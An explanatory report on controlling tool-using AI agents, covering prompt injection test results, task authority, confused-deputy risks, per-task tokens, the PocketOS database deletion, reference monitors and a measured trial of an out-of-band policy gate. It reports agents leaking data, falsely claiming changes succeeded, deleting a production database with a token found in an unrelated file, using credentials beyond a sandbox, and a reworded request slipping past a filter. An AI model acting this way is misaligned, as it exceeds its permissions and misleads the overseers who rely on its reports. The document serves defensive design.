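Much of what an agent does can be undone. Staff can restore a changed phone number if the CRM system keeps a history, and accountants can correct a wrong ledger entry with a new one. In Anthropic's own count, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If almost everything can be repaired, occasional injections might be acceptable, much as shops accept some fraud on card payments.

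A correcting entry repairs the books but doesn't bring back money that has left the bank, and a company cannot recall customer data once an outsider has it. Disclosure was one of the most common failures in the tests by Sadon and colleagues. In 249 runs, models sent or tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience. The data included patient identifiers and a confidential score for how likely a customer was to leave.

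Somebody also has to notice an error before they can reverse it, and the agent's own account is unreliable. In 290 runs, models made false claims about their actions or the records, typically by telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through when the system had refused it. In most of the successful attacks in the March competition, the agent made a harmful change and its reply gave no hint of it.

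Chen and colleagues found a related failure in agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits. These agents often carried out a harmful action and then refused it, probably because they sent several tool calls in one batch without considering each one. Anyone who read only the final reply would think the model had enforced the rule, even though the action had already been carried out.

This premise therefore holds for a minority of actions, and the argument is strongest for those, such as when an agent pays suppliers or answers strangers with access to customer data. Relying on the model may be sensible if the agent only sorts tickets into categories and staff see the result the same day.

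### How much the argument proves

A more robust model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The attack success rate in that test fell by nearly two thirds between two versions of Opus, from 5.5% to 2.0%, but this doesn't limit how much the remaining attacks can cost. If code outside the model refuses any refund above $100, a successful injection can't produce a $5,000 refund. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both conclude that agents need controls outside the model as well as better training.

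Companies let employees handle money even though people fall for fraudulent emails, but they don't usually rely on one employee's judgement for large payments. They have spent a long time building limits and second signatures around it. Employees also differ from one another, so a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, while a text that fools an agent has a good chance of working again because every copy runs on the same model with the same instructions.

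Controls outside the model can also fail, as Salesforce's check on trusted addresses did in SalesBleed. Programmers can correct a faulty check for every input that triggers the fault, while retraining a model only changes how likely it is to fail. A check can use only the information it receives, though. It can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't tell whether a customer's story is true, so the quality of the model still matters a great deal for such judgments.

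Sadon and colleagues used such a control in their experiment. The agents reached the business systems through a gateway, a program that let them read anything and blocked every change. Models attempted many harmful changes, but none took effect, whichever model was running. The gateway couldn't correct a false answer to the user, and it blocked legitimate changes along with harmful ones. Blocking every change was fine for an experiment, but a shop that wants its agent to issue refunds needs a check that allows legitimate refunds and blocks the others.

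## The difference between having access and having authority

A refund is legitimate if someone entitled to approve it has done so in that case. The online shop's payment system can't check this, because the agent's call looks the same whether the shop owes the customer $40 or the agent has followed instructions in a planted note.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a call, for example the shop's support agent. Authorisation determines what that caller may do on a system, such as issue refunds of up to $100. Task authority is permission, rather than the technical ability, to take a particular action for a particular assignment. As OpenAI writes in its guide for security teams, "A runtime credential is not task authority". Backends have handled authentication and authorisation for decades, but a tool call normally carries no information about the assignment.

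### A renewal that nobody approved

The gap can matter without an attacker, as in OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that renews a lapsing document-signing subscription. The payment fails one of three checks:

| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Is this the company's invoice agent? | Yes |
| Authorisation | May it pay this vendor this amount? | Yes |
| Task authority | Does processing invoices include renewing this contract? | No |

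OpenAI puts the renewal outside the task because signing a contract has legal ramifications. An ordinary invoice is for money the company already owes, whereas a renewal creates a new obligation. Payment limits and vendor lists can't distinguish the two. A lower limit would block large invoices and still let a cheap renewal through, and the company can't remove the vendor from the approved list while it still has other bills to pay there. OpenAI would define the agent's authority by its task and require independent approval for any new commitment, so routine invoices still go through. The agent can't give that approval itself, for the same reason accountants insist on separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both start and approve a transaction.

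The limits of a task aren't always this clear. If a manager had told the agent to do whatever it takes to keep invoices moving, the renewal would arguably have been part of the job. An employee could ask what the manager meant, but software can enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down, so a company that describes tasks vaguely will get weak enforcement.

An agent can also have the authority to do a task without the access it requires. Suppose a manager asks it to correct a customer's phone number, but its credential only permits reading. The update fails harmlessly, but the agent may then look for another credential that works.

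Common forms of authorisation are too coarse to limit an agent to a particular task. OAuth, on which MCP builds its authorisation rules, lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token with an expiry time and a scope, which lists what the program may do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can permit an agent to call a transfer function but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify the amount and recipient, but each call then needs its own permission, so the user must confirm every step. The paper proposes deriving the permitted operations from the task the user set, so that one approval covers all of them and a fixed rule checks each call.

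*Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth also doesn't define the user's own authority. A clerk who has no right to sign contracts can't pass that right to an agent, but the company has to record this limit somewhere other than the agent's scopes.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew long before language models that a program can have the access to do something without the authority to do it. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records.

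One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user presumably had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy traces the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it could not indicate which it was using for a given file.

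The obvious repairs to the compiler don't work. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It also couldn't refuse every file in the compiler's directory, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy stresses that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone added the licence. A company does something similar when it gives a new tool to an agent that was safe without it.

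Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then request the billing file under the user's authority, and the system would correctly refuse. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give. The compiler writes its statistics using a separate capability, which keeps its own authority separate from the user's.

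Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, which built a capability system called KeyKOS, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than the alternatives because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks.

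### How far the comparison with agents goes

The shop's support agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its service account can read every customer record, but each customer is entitled to see only their own. If a customer's message names somebody else's order and the agent looks it up, the CRM system checks the service account and returns the record. In SalesBleed, too, a stranger wrote the instruction and the agent carried it out with an employee's access.

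*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent mistakes the request for an authorized instruction. For example, a support agent that can't pay refunds might get one paid by asking the finance agent.

Capabilities would help with all of these. When a customer signs in and complains about order 118, the shop's software could give the agent a reference that lets it read that order and refund at most what the customer paid. An injected instruction to open another customer's order would then fail even if the shop didn't recognise the injection and the model obeyed it, because the agent would have no reference for that order to give the CRM system.

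The comparison is weaker when it comes to choosing which capability to use. The compiler ran fixed code, so its programmers knew which line wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could attach the right capability to each. A model chooses as it runs, and injected text can influence that choice. If the agent holds the customer's narrow capability and also a broad one from the company, an attacker can try to steer it towards the broad one. The shop therefore has to keep the broad capability away from the agent while it handles that customer, since labelling the two clearly isn't enough.

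Capabilities also do little to prevent what the invoice agent did. Nobody without authority asked for the renewal; the agent inferred it from its own assignment, and a capability to pay that vendor would have allowed the payment, as designed. Likewise, the agent's capability would permit the refund on order 118 whether or not the customer had paid twice.

Giving an agent a separate capability for each action would not prevent the combinations behind Willison's trifecta. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly points out that a token allowing an agent to read documents and send email doesn't forbid using the two together to send confidential data to an outsider.

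### An identity for the agent and a token for the task

OpenAI's guide recommends issuing credentials for each task instead of leaving permanent ones with the agent. For example, if a support manager at the shop asked an agent to settle the complaint about order 118, the agent would receive credentials for that task.

The agent first needs an identity separate from the manager's login. OpenAI would build this identity from several parts, including an inventory of the agent's software, an identifier for the running program and an identifier for the task. If the agent used the manager's login, the CRM system couldn't identify which of them had opened a record.

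When the manager assigns the work, the company's software creates a task token that ties the running agent to that manager. The token can also state a purpose and limits, in this case one order and a refund of up to $40. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits how much authority passes to the agent.

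To reach the ledger, the agent's harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works for a single resource and action, such as reading payments for order 118. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how this works under the on-behalf-of scheme, an extension of OAuth. The agent presents its own credential with the user's original token, and an authorisation server issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. A backend can then apply a stricter policy to the agent than to the manager. The agent also doesn't have to hold the credentials itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, a system that handles requests for the length of a session without exposing reusable credentials to the agent.

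The refund needs a second exchange to obtain a credential that can move money. OpenAI wants the payment system to enforce its own authorisation, even though the server has already checked the token. If the agent needs to do more than the task allows, it should pause while somebody decides whether to grant more authority. *AI Identity* describes a flow in which the identity provider, the service that manages logins, sends a prompt to a device the user has registered in advance. Because the approval doesn't pass through the agent, the agent can't fake it. A prompt like this would suit the subscription renewal, provided it went to someone entitled to sign the contract.

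An agent's authority for a task should expire when the task ends. Ending a task early takes two separate operations, stopping the agent and revoking its authority. A service may still hold a valid token after the agent stops, and revoking a token doesn't halt work already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents working for it may keep running.

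*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for permissions that grow broader, longer-lived or harder to attribute between the start of a task and the final tool call. Token exchange is only a partial defence because, according to *Bounded Agents*, it can record a chain of acting parties but doesn't make the infrastructure narrow the permission at each step. If the manager's agent passes the refund to a second agent, the second may receive all of the first agent's permissions. Permission also doesn't change with what the agent has already done, so a credential for refunds of up to $40 might allow ten of them unless the payment system tracks how many have been issued.

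The hardest part is probably writing down the task. If a token's stated purpose is "process invoices", a payment system can't use it to check whether a renewal is part of the task. A list of approved invoices with matching purchase orders would work much better, since the renewal wouldn't be on it. But if the agent produces that list, the company is again relying on the model.

### What the standards bodies have settled

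A company can already build much of this from existing OAuth features, but different vendors' versions may not work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a common model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) bases its model on OAuth 2.0 and an existing architecture for identifying running software, and defines no new protocols. The IETF's July text also lists identifying gaps in existing standards as an aim.

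This document, by Kasselman and colleagues, was still an individual draft when OpenAI described it as one in August. By 9 September an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group has taken on the work, but the text is not a standard and its details can still change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or change with each task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. NIST released the paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. According to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600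 formal responses and plans a demonstration project. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Companies may most need a standard format for recording who delegated what to whom. In April, *AI Identity* reported that both the NIST project and industry guidance described the lack of one as a gap that blocks enterprise adoption. Without a standard format, a company whose agents call other companies' agents may have trouble reading the rest of the delegation chain, even if it records its own part well.

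### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

Most of what is public about the agent's behaviour comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, wrote before anyone had recovered the data. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its work. Crane says he had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete anything else. The deletion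 took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still being billed through the payment company Stripe but were missing from the restored database, and he expected this to take weeks to reconcile.

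Railway confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab says that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account and that Railway's software treated it like any other request. The website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but a program that called Railway directly could delete a volume at once, with no way to undo it. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. This presumably comes from Crane, because Railway couldn't have seen from its servers what PocketOS had asked Cursor to do.

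Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they couldn't. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both may have a point. The narrower tokens cover less of an account, but Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for the separate OAuth option. A token for managing live domains might well have needed access to production, and limiting it to production wouldn't have stopped it from deleting the database there.

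Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. The backups had only looked unavailable, according to Abdelwahab, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. It now delays direct deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

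Other listings add little independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database lists the agent as "reportedly" running Opus 4.6, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary.

Crane gave great weight to what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That account is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rules themselves are more informative. The agent quoted one that banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them, but read literally, that rule didn't cover deleting a database.

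PocketOS was closer to the subscription renewal. The token passed authentication and authorisation, but the agent had no task authority for the deletion. It wasn't a confused-deputy case in Hardy's sense, because there is no sign of an attacker and nobody without authority asked the agent for anything. A credential issued for one domain change would have expired long before the deletion, and the file would have held nothing useful.

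Railway now recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only of calls that go through the server. An agent that can also run its own commands could still find an old token and call Railway directly, as the agent in this case did.

Anthropic has since measured how often its models do something similar. It placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The large drop from 39% suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. The difference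 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to mean much.

These figures don't show how often a company should expect another incident like PocketOS, because none of them covers Opus 4.6 and a weakened sandbox differs from an ordinary office. Mythos 5.2's output also included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even at 3.1%, a company that leaves powerful tokens in files its agents can read is relying on the model not to use them.

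## What a governance gate is and how it handles one call

A company that doesn't want to rely on the model to limit its own actions can put a governance gate between the agent and its tools. Every tool call must pass through this gate, a component outside the model that permits, denies, narrows or holds the call before it runs. Narrowing a call means letting a smaller version of it through, such as a request for 20 customer records instead of 500. The requirement to cover every call is hard to meet if the agent can also run its own commands, as the one at PocketOS could, because it may then have a way around the gate.

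### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, so it asked a panel of experts how to protect secret data from a malicious user with a legitimate login. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's recommendation to build such systems around a reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program or its user may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write".

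Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker could switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know the checks are right.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

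An agent with a gated refund tool and an ungated tool for running commands has the same flaw as the Honeywell machine. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools sees only the actions the agent declares. The paper describes a lower-level monitor that watches all of an agent's input and output. Whether a gate is always invoked therefore depends on where the company puts it and what else the agent can reach.

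Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the requirement of constant checking its usual name, complete mediation, three years after Anderson's report. A system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also needs a foolproof way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the permission may have changed since. If the online shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $50 at noon, a gate that reuses the morning's decisions will still allow an $80 refund.

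They also recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule grants it. Mistakes are then easier to notice, because they usually lock out somebody who complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let somebody in unnoticed.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of these principles, such as giving each program the fewest privileges it needs, had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is some reason to expect that many companies' gates will miss a few of their agents' calls.

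The part of a gate that makes the decision has become easier to keep small. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used automated reasoning to prove several properties of the engine behind Cedar, a language for writing access policies. One is that the engine refuses any request that no rule permits. *Agenra* (2026) describes an agent monitor whose core functions also have machine-checked proofs. The proofs don't cover the software around that core, such as the code that translates the policy and the code that passes on approved calls. A company with a proven decision engine could still lose money if the software in front of the engine passed it an incorrect description of a call.

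### Prompt rules, filters, reviewers and logs

Vendors apply words like "guardrail" and "governance" to several things that are not gates. IBM's agent CUGA has several of these, which makes them easier to compare. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious user tells CUGA to delete every contact in the CRM system. A filter checks the request against restricted phrases and topics, and blocks it before the agent starts work. The user then rewords the request and gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database. Another component scans that code, finds the dangerous call and holds it until a person decides whether to allow it.

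Only the component that held the call is a gate. It examined the action itself, which was the same however the user worded the request, whereas the filter judged a description of the action. But the gate holds calls only to tools that somebody has listed as sensitive, so a call to an unlisted tool would run unchecked.

CUGA also adds step-by-step instructions to the model's prompt. These are not a gate either, but they can help an agent complete many more tasks. On a benchmark of 26 back-office tasks, CUGA's success rate with an open-weight model rose from 46.2% without policies to 78.2% with five policies, including instructions for multi-step questions and warnings about unreliable tools.

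A content filter can also sit at the same point as a gate and inspect the tool call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) scans each call's arguments for 22 patterns associated with attacks before a separate policy check. It blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's own test set, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries whose conditions contained an "or", as many SQL injection attacks do. A policy based on the call's meaning would instead check whether the agent may read that table. A pattern scan can also miss an improper refund, because "refund, order 118, $40" contains nothing suspicious even when the shop owes the customer nothing.

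An output reviewer is a second model that reads the agent's message before the user does. It can withhold a message that contains a card number, but by then the agent has read the number and any refund has gone through. Companies can also have the second model review each proposed command before it runs, and *Tether* (2026) reports that many production harnesses do so. That review happens early enough, but a model still makes the decision, and planted text may steer it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) instead uses gates that compute a fixed function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

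A log records an agent's actions but can't stop them. Saltzer and Schroeder compared relying on records to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They thought this worked poorly for computers, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the records of it. A log that nobody can alter would meet that objection, but the company would still learn about a payment only after the money had left.

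### Eight steps for one call

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gate in unusual detail in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs such a system in production, and in August they presented a simplified version for others to test. They call the design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement because the policy stays outside the channel through which the model reads and writes.

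Suppose a manager at the online shop asks an agent which customers have complained about paying twice. The agent calls a tool that lists customer records, with a filter for double payments and a limit of 500. The gate handles the call in eight steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's registered identity. The identity doesn't come from the call's arguments, so the model can't pass itself off as a different agent.
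2. A connector, which is software written for that particular backend, translates the call into fixed terms. Here the action is "list", the resource is "customer records", and the arguments are the filter and the limit.
3. The gate finds the rules that match the agent, the action, the resource and any further conditions.
4. It combines those rules into a decision to deny, defer or permit. A denied call ends there. A deferred call waits, without reaching the backend, for a decision from outside the agent.
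5. If the decision is to permit, the gate shapes the request. It may add a condition to the filter, lower the limit, or remove fields that the agent isn't allowed to write.
6. The gate sends the shaped request to the backend, using a credential that the agent never holds.
7. It shapes the response by dropping records, removing fields and masking values. Only the result of this step enters the model's input.
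8. It records the decision and the changes it made.

The translation in the second step needs the most scrutiny. If the connector leaves out an operation or a field, the company can't write a rule about it and has to block that operation or control it in some other way. The results a tool returns are often harder to translate than the call itself. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared their output format. For the rest, somebody has to write that description and keep it accurate. Terminal commands are harder still, because the same command can do different things on different machines. *Tether* handles this by running the command in isolation and inferring its meaning from what it tries to read, copy or send.

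Other gates use different steps. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gate that checks the call's format, the user's permissions, the boundary between business customers, the level of risk, and whether the same request has already run. The gate then executes the call itself, and no other part of the system can act on the outside world.

Designers also disagree about what to tell the agent after a refusal. Millstone and colleagues tell the agent only that the call failed, because a reason could reveal the policy to an attacker. Reddy and colleagues built gates that return the reason so that the agent can find a permitted way to do the job, and they suspect that some of the improvement they measured came from this feedback. A company could reasonably explain refusals to an agent that only staff use and withhold the explanation from one that talks to strangers.

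### How the rules become one decision

Millstone and colleagues write the fourth step as a formula:

g = GateMeet(κ; D_S, D_A)

The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for everything the gate knows about the call. It has five parts, κ = (A, a, o, x, h):

- A is the agent, as the platform identified it.
- a is the action, here "list".
- o is the resource, here the customer records.
- x is the complete set of arguments, here the filter and the limit of 500.
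- h is trusted information from outside the call, such as the time of day or whether a customer has disputed a payment.

Two policies apply to the call. The owner policy, S, comes from the person responsible for the data, who at the shop might be the head of customer service. The agent policy, P_A, covers one registered agent and is usually written by whoever built it. D_S and D_A are the sets of rules in S and P_A, respectively, that match κ. The result, g, is deny, defer or permit.

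"Meet" is a term from order theory, the branch of mathematics about rankings. The meet of several items is the highest item that ranks no higher than any of them. The three decisions, from lowest to highest, are deny, defer and permit, so the meet of several decisions is the strictest of them. If the owner's rules permit a call and the agent's rules defer it, the gate defers it.

Every call starts out denied. Before the gate takes the meet, a permit in the owner policy must match the call to make it eligible for any other outcome. Permits in the agent policy cannot make it eligible.

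| Matching owner rules | Matching agent rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Permit | Deny |
| Permit | None | Permit |
| Permit | Defer | Defer |
| Defer | Permit | Defer |
| Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Deny | Permit | Deny |

In the second row, D_A is empty and adds no restriction, so an agent whose policy doesn't mention refunds can make any refund the owner allows. To prevent this, the builder has to write a rule that forbids refunds.

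The backend credential is not in the formula, but it still applies when the call runs, so the backend can't do anything the credential doesn't cover, even if the gate permits it.

The trusted information in h could include a list of approved invoices, which would let the owner policy refuse the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example.

### Why the agent policy can only narrow

The gate combines the owner's rules with those from the agent policy and takes the strictest result. Adding a rule from the agent policy therefore can't make the outcome more lenient than the owner's rules alone would.

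The later steps follow the same pattern. The gate combines limits on the number of records by taking the lowest. It combines lists of visible fields by keeping only the fields that appear on every list, and it joins filter conditions with "and", so a record must satisfy all of them. From this, Millstone and colleagues prove that the two policies together never allow anything that the owner policy alone would not:

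T(Π_S,A) ⊆ T(Π_S)

Here Π (pi) is the plan for a call, which consists of the decision and the changes to the request and the response. T is the set of exchanges that a plan allows. Π_S,A is the plan under both policies and Π_S is the plan under the owner policy alone, so the formula means that every exchange Π_S,A allows is also allowed by Π_S.

This lets a company have the data owner limit what an agent can access and the builder write the agent's rules within that limit. The builder wants the agent to succeed and will tend to ask for broad access, while the data owner is accountable for a leak. The builder can tighten the agent's rules at any time without asking the owner, because no mistake in those rules can take the agent past the owner's limit.

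For the proof to hold in practice, a company has to make sure that agents can't drop their identity and that the connector combines filter conditions correctly or refuses the call when it can't. An agent that drops its identity is no longer bound by its own policy and gets everything the owner allows to any agent. The proof also doesn't cover masking of patterns in free text, because two partly masked versions of a note may each reveal something the other hides.

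### From 500 records to 20

In the shop's example, the agent asks for 500 records. The owner policy allows at most 100 per call, and the agent policy allows 20. The gate takes the lowest of the three:

min(500, 100, 20) = 20

The gate asks the backend for 20 records and counts those that come back, in case the backend ignores the limit. If the agent's builder had written 200 by mistake, the limit would have been min(500, 100, 200) = 100, so the owner's limit would still have held. If the agent had asked for only 10 records, it would have got 10.

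The model may mistake the 20 records for the full list and tell the manager that 20 customers complained. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge this risk but add that a warning can reveal that protected records exist.

The limit also applies to each call separately. An agent that may read 20 records at a time can collect 500 in 25 calls if each call returns a different page. Preventing this requires a rule that counts earlier calls, and the released version has no such rule.

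### One deny against a permit

The released gate uses Cedar to decide whether to allow a call. Cedar denies the call if any matching policy forbids it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the call if any matching policy permits it. If no policy matches, Cedar denies the call.

The owner policy that governs the $40 refund on order 118 might have two rules. One permits the support agent to issue refunds of up to $100. The other forbids refunds on any order that the customer has disputed with their bank, because the bank may also return the money. If the customer has disputed order 118, both rules match and the gate denies the refund. Adding more permits or reordering the rules would not change this, so someone can tell what the dispute rule does without reading the rest of the policy.

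An error in evaluating a rule can let a forbidden call through. Suppose the record for order 118 has no field for disputes. Cedar can't evaluate the rule that forbids the refund, so it skips that rule, and the rule that permits the refund still applies. Cedar's designers chose this so that one faulty rule couldn't make an application refuse every request. The engine also reports the error so that the surrounding software can refuse the call instead, as it should when the gate guards payments. Millstone and colleagues specify that a failed evaluation blocks the call. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a gate crashes, which kept faulty code from adding wrong refusals to their experiment but would be a poor choice for refunds.

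### The trial

Millstone and colleagues tested the released version on 71 tasks. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and worked in mock copies of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, a service-desk system. Each task ran three times in each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for 3,621 runs in total. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that could reword its request after every reply, for up to 15 turns.

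The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and agents with the same rules plus the gate. A run counted as a trace failure if the recorded events showed protected data reaching the model, an exact protected value appearing in the final answer, or a forbidden change going through. A run counted as safe and useful if it had no trace failure, the agent used the expected tools and finished, and a judging model found that the agent had done the allowed work without revealing a protected fact. The table gives the rates across all four models.

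| Outcome | No rules or gate | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, the agents repeated protected values far less often but read almost as much protected data as before. With the gate, only two exact values still appeared in answers, and the agents had worked out both from information the gate permitted.

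Most of the fall from 57.6% to 0.2% comes from protected data no longer reaching the model. A gate that removes those fields almost guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software followed its policy. For a company that cares only about what leaves its systems or changes in them, data leaks fell from 3.7% to 0.2% and forbidden changes fell from 5.5% to zero. These reductions are smaller, but a forbidden change in one run out of 18 would be intolerable in a ledger. Keeping protected data from the model also matters because an agent can't be tricked into repeating data it has never read.

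The raw rates also give too much weight to some scenarios. The 71 tasks are variants of 35 scenarios, and one scenario accounts for 12 of them. In their main analysis, Millstone and colleagues therefore compared the same tasks with and without the gate and gave each scenario equal weight. By this measure, the gate cut trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2) when scored by the main judging model and by 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) when scored by a second one. The gate reduced trace failures in 23 of the 34 scenarios with usable data, made no difference in 11, and increased them in none.

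The gate also reduced trace failures caused by the attacker that adapted to each reply. These failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the gate.

However, agents behind the gate fulfilled only 60.9% of tasks, down 18 points from 79.1% with prompt rules alone. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy called for the gate to deny or hold the request, but the scoring still counted the requested action as work to complete, so no agent behind the gate fulfilled any of them. If agents with prompt rules alone fulfilled those 12 at their average rate, those tasks account for about 13 of the 18 points. The other five or so would be a real loss of permitted work, which agents could no longer finish with the data still available to them.

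### Against an output reviewer

In a separate comparison, Millstone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an output reviewer in place of the gate. The reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each message from the agent and either passed it or replaced it. Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of runs with the reviewer and in none with the gate, with an estimated paired difference of 43.4 percentage points (27.7 to 59.3). The rate of safe and useful completion was 19.7% with the reviewer and 63.0% with the gate, with a paired difference of 32.0 points (18.8 to 46.0).

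This comparison favors the gate, because a reviewer that reads only messages can't keep data away from the agent or stop a change, and failing to do either counts as a trace failure. The safe and useful score has the same bias because it excludes every run with a trace failure. The share of fulfilled tasks doesn't have this bias, and there the gate led by less, 66.2% to 58.7%. Part of that lead arose because the reviewer sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, while the gate needed none.

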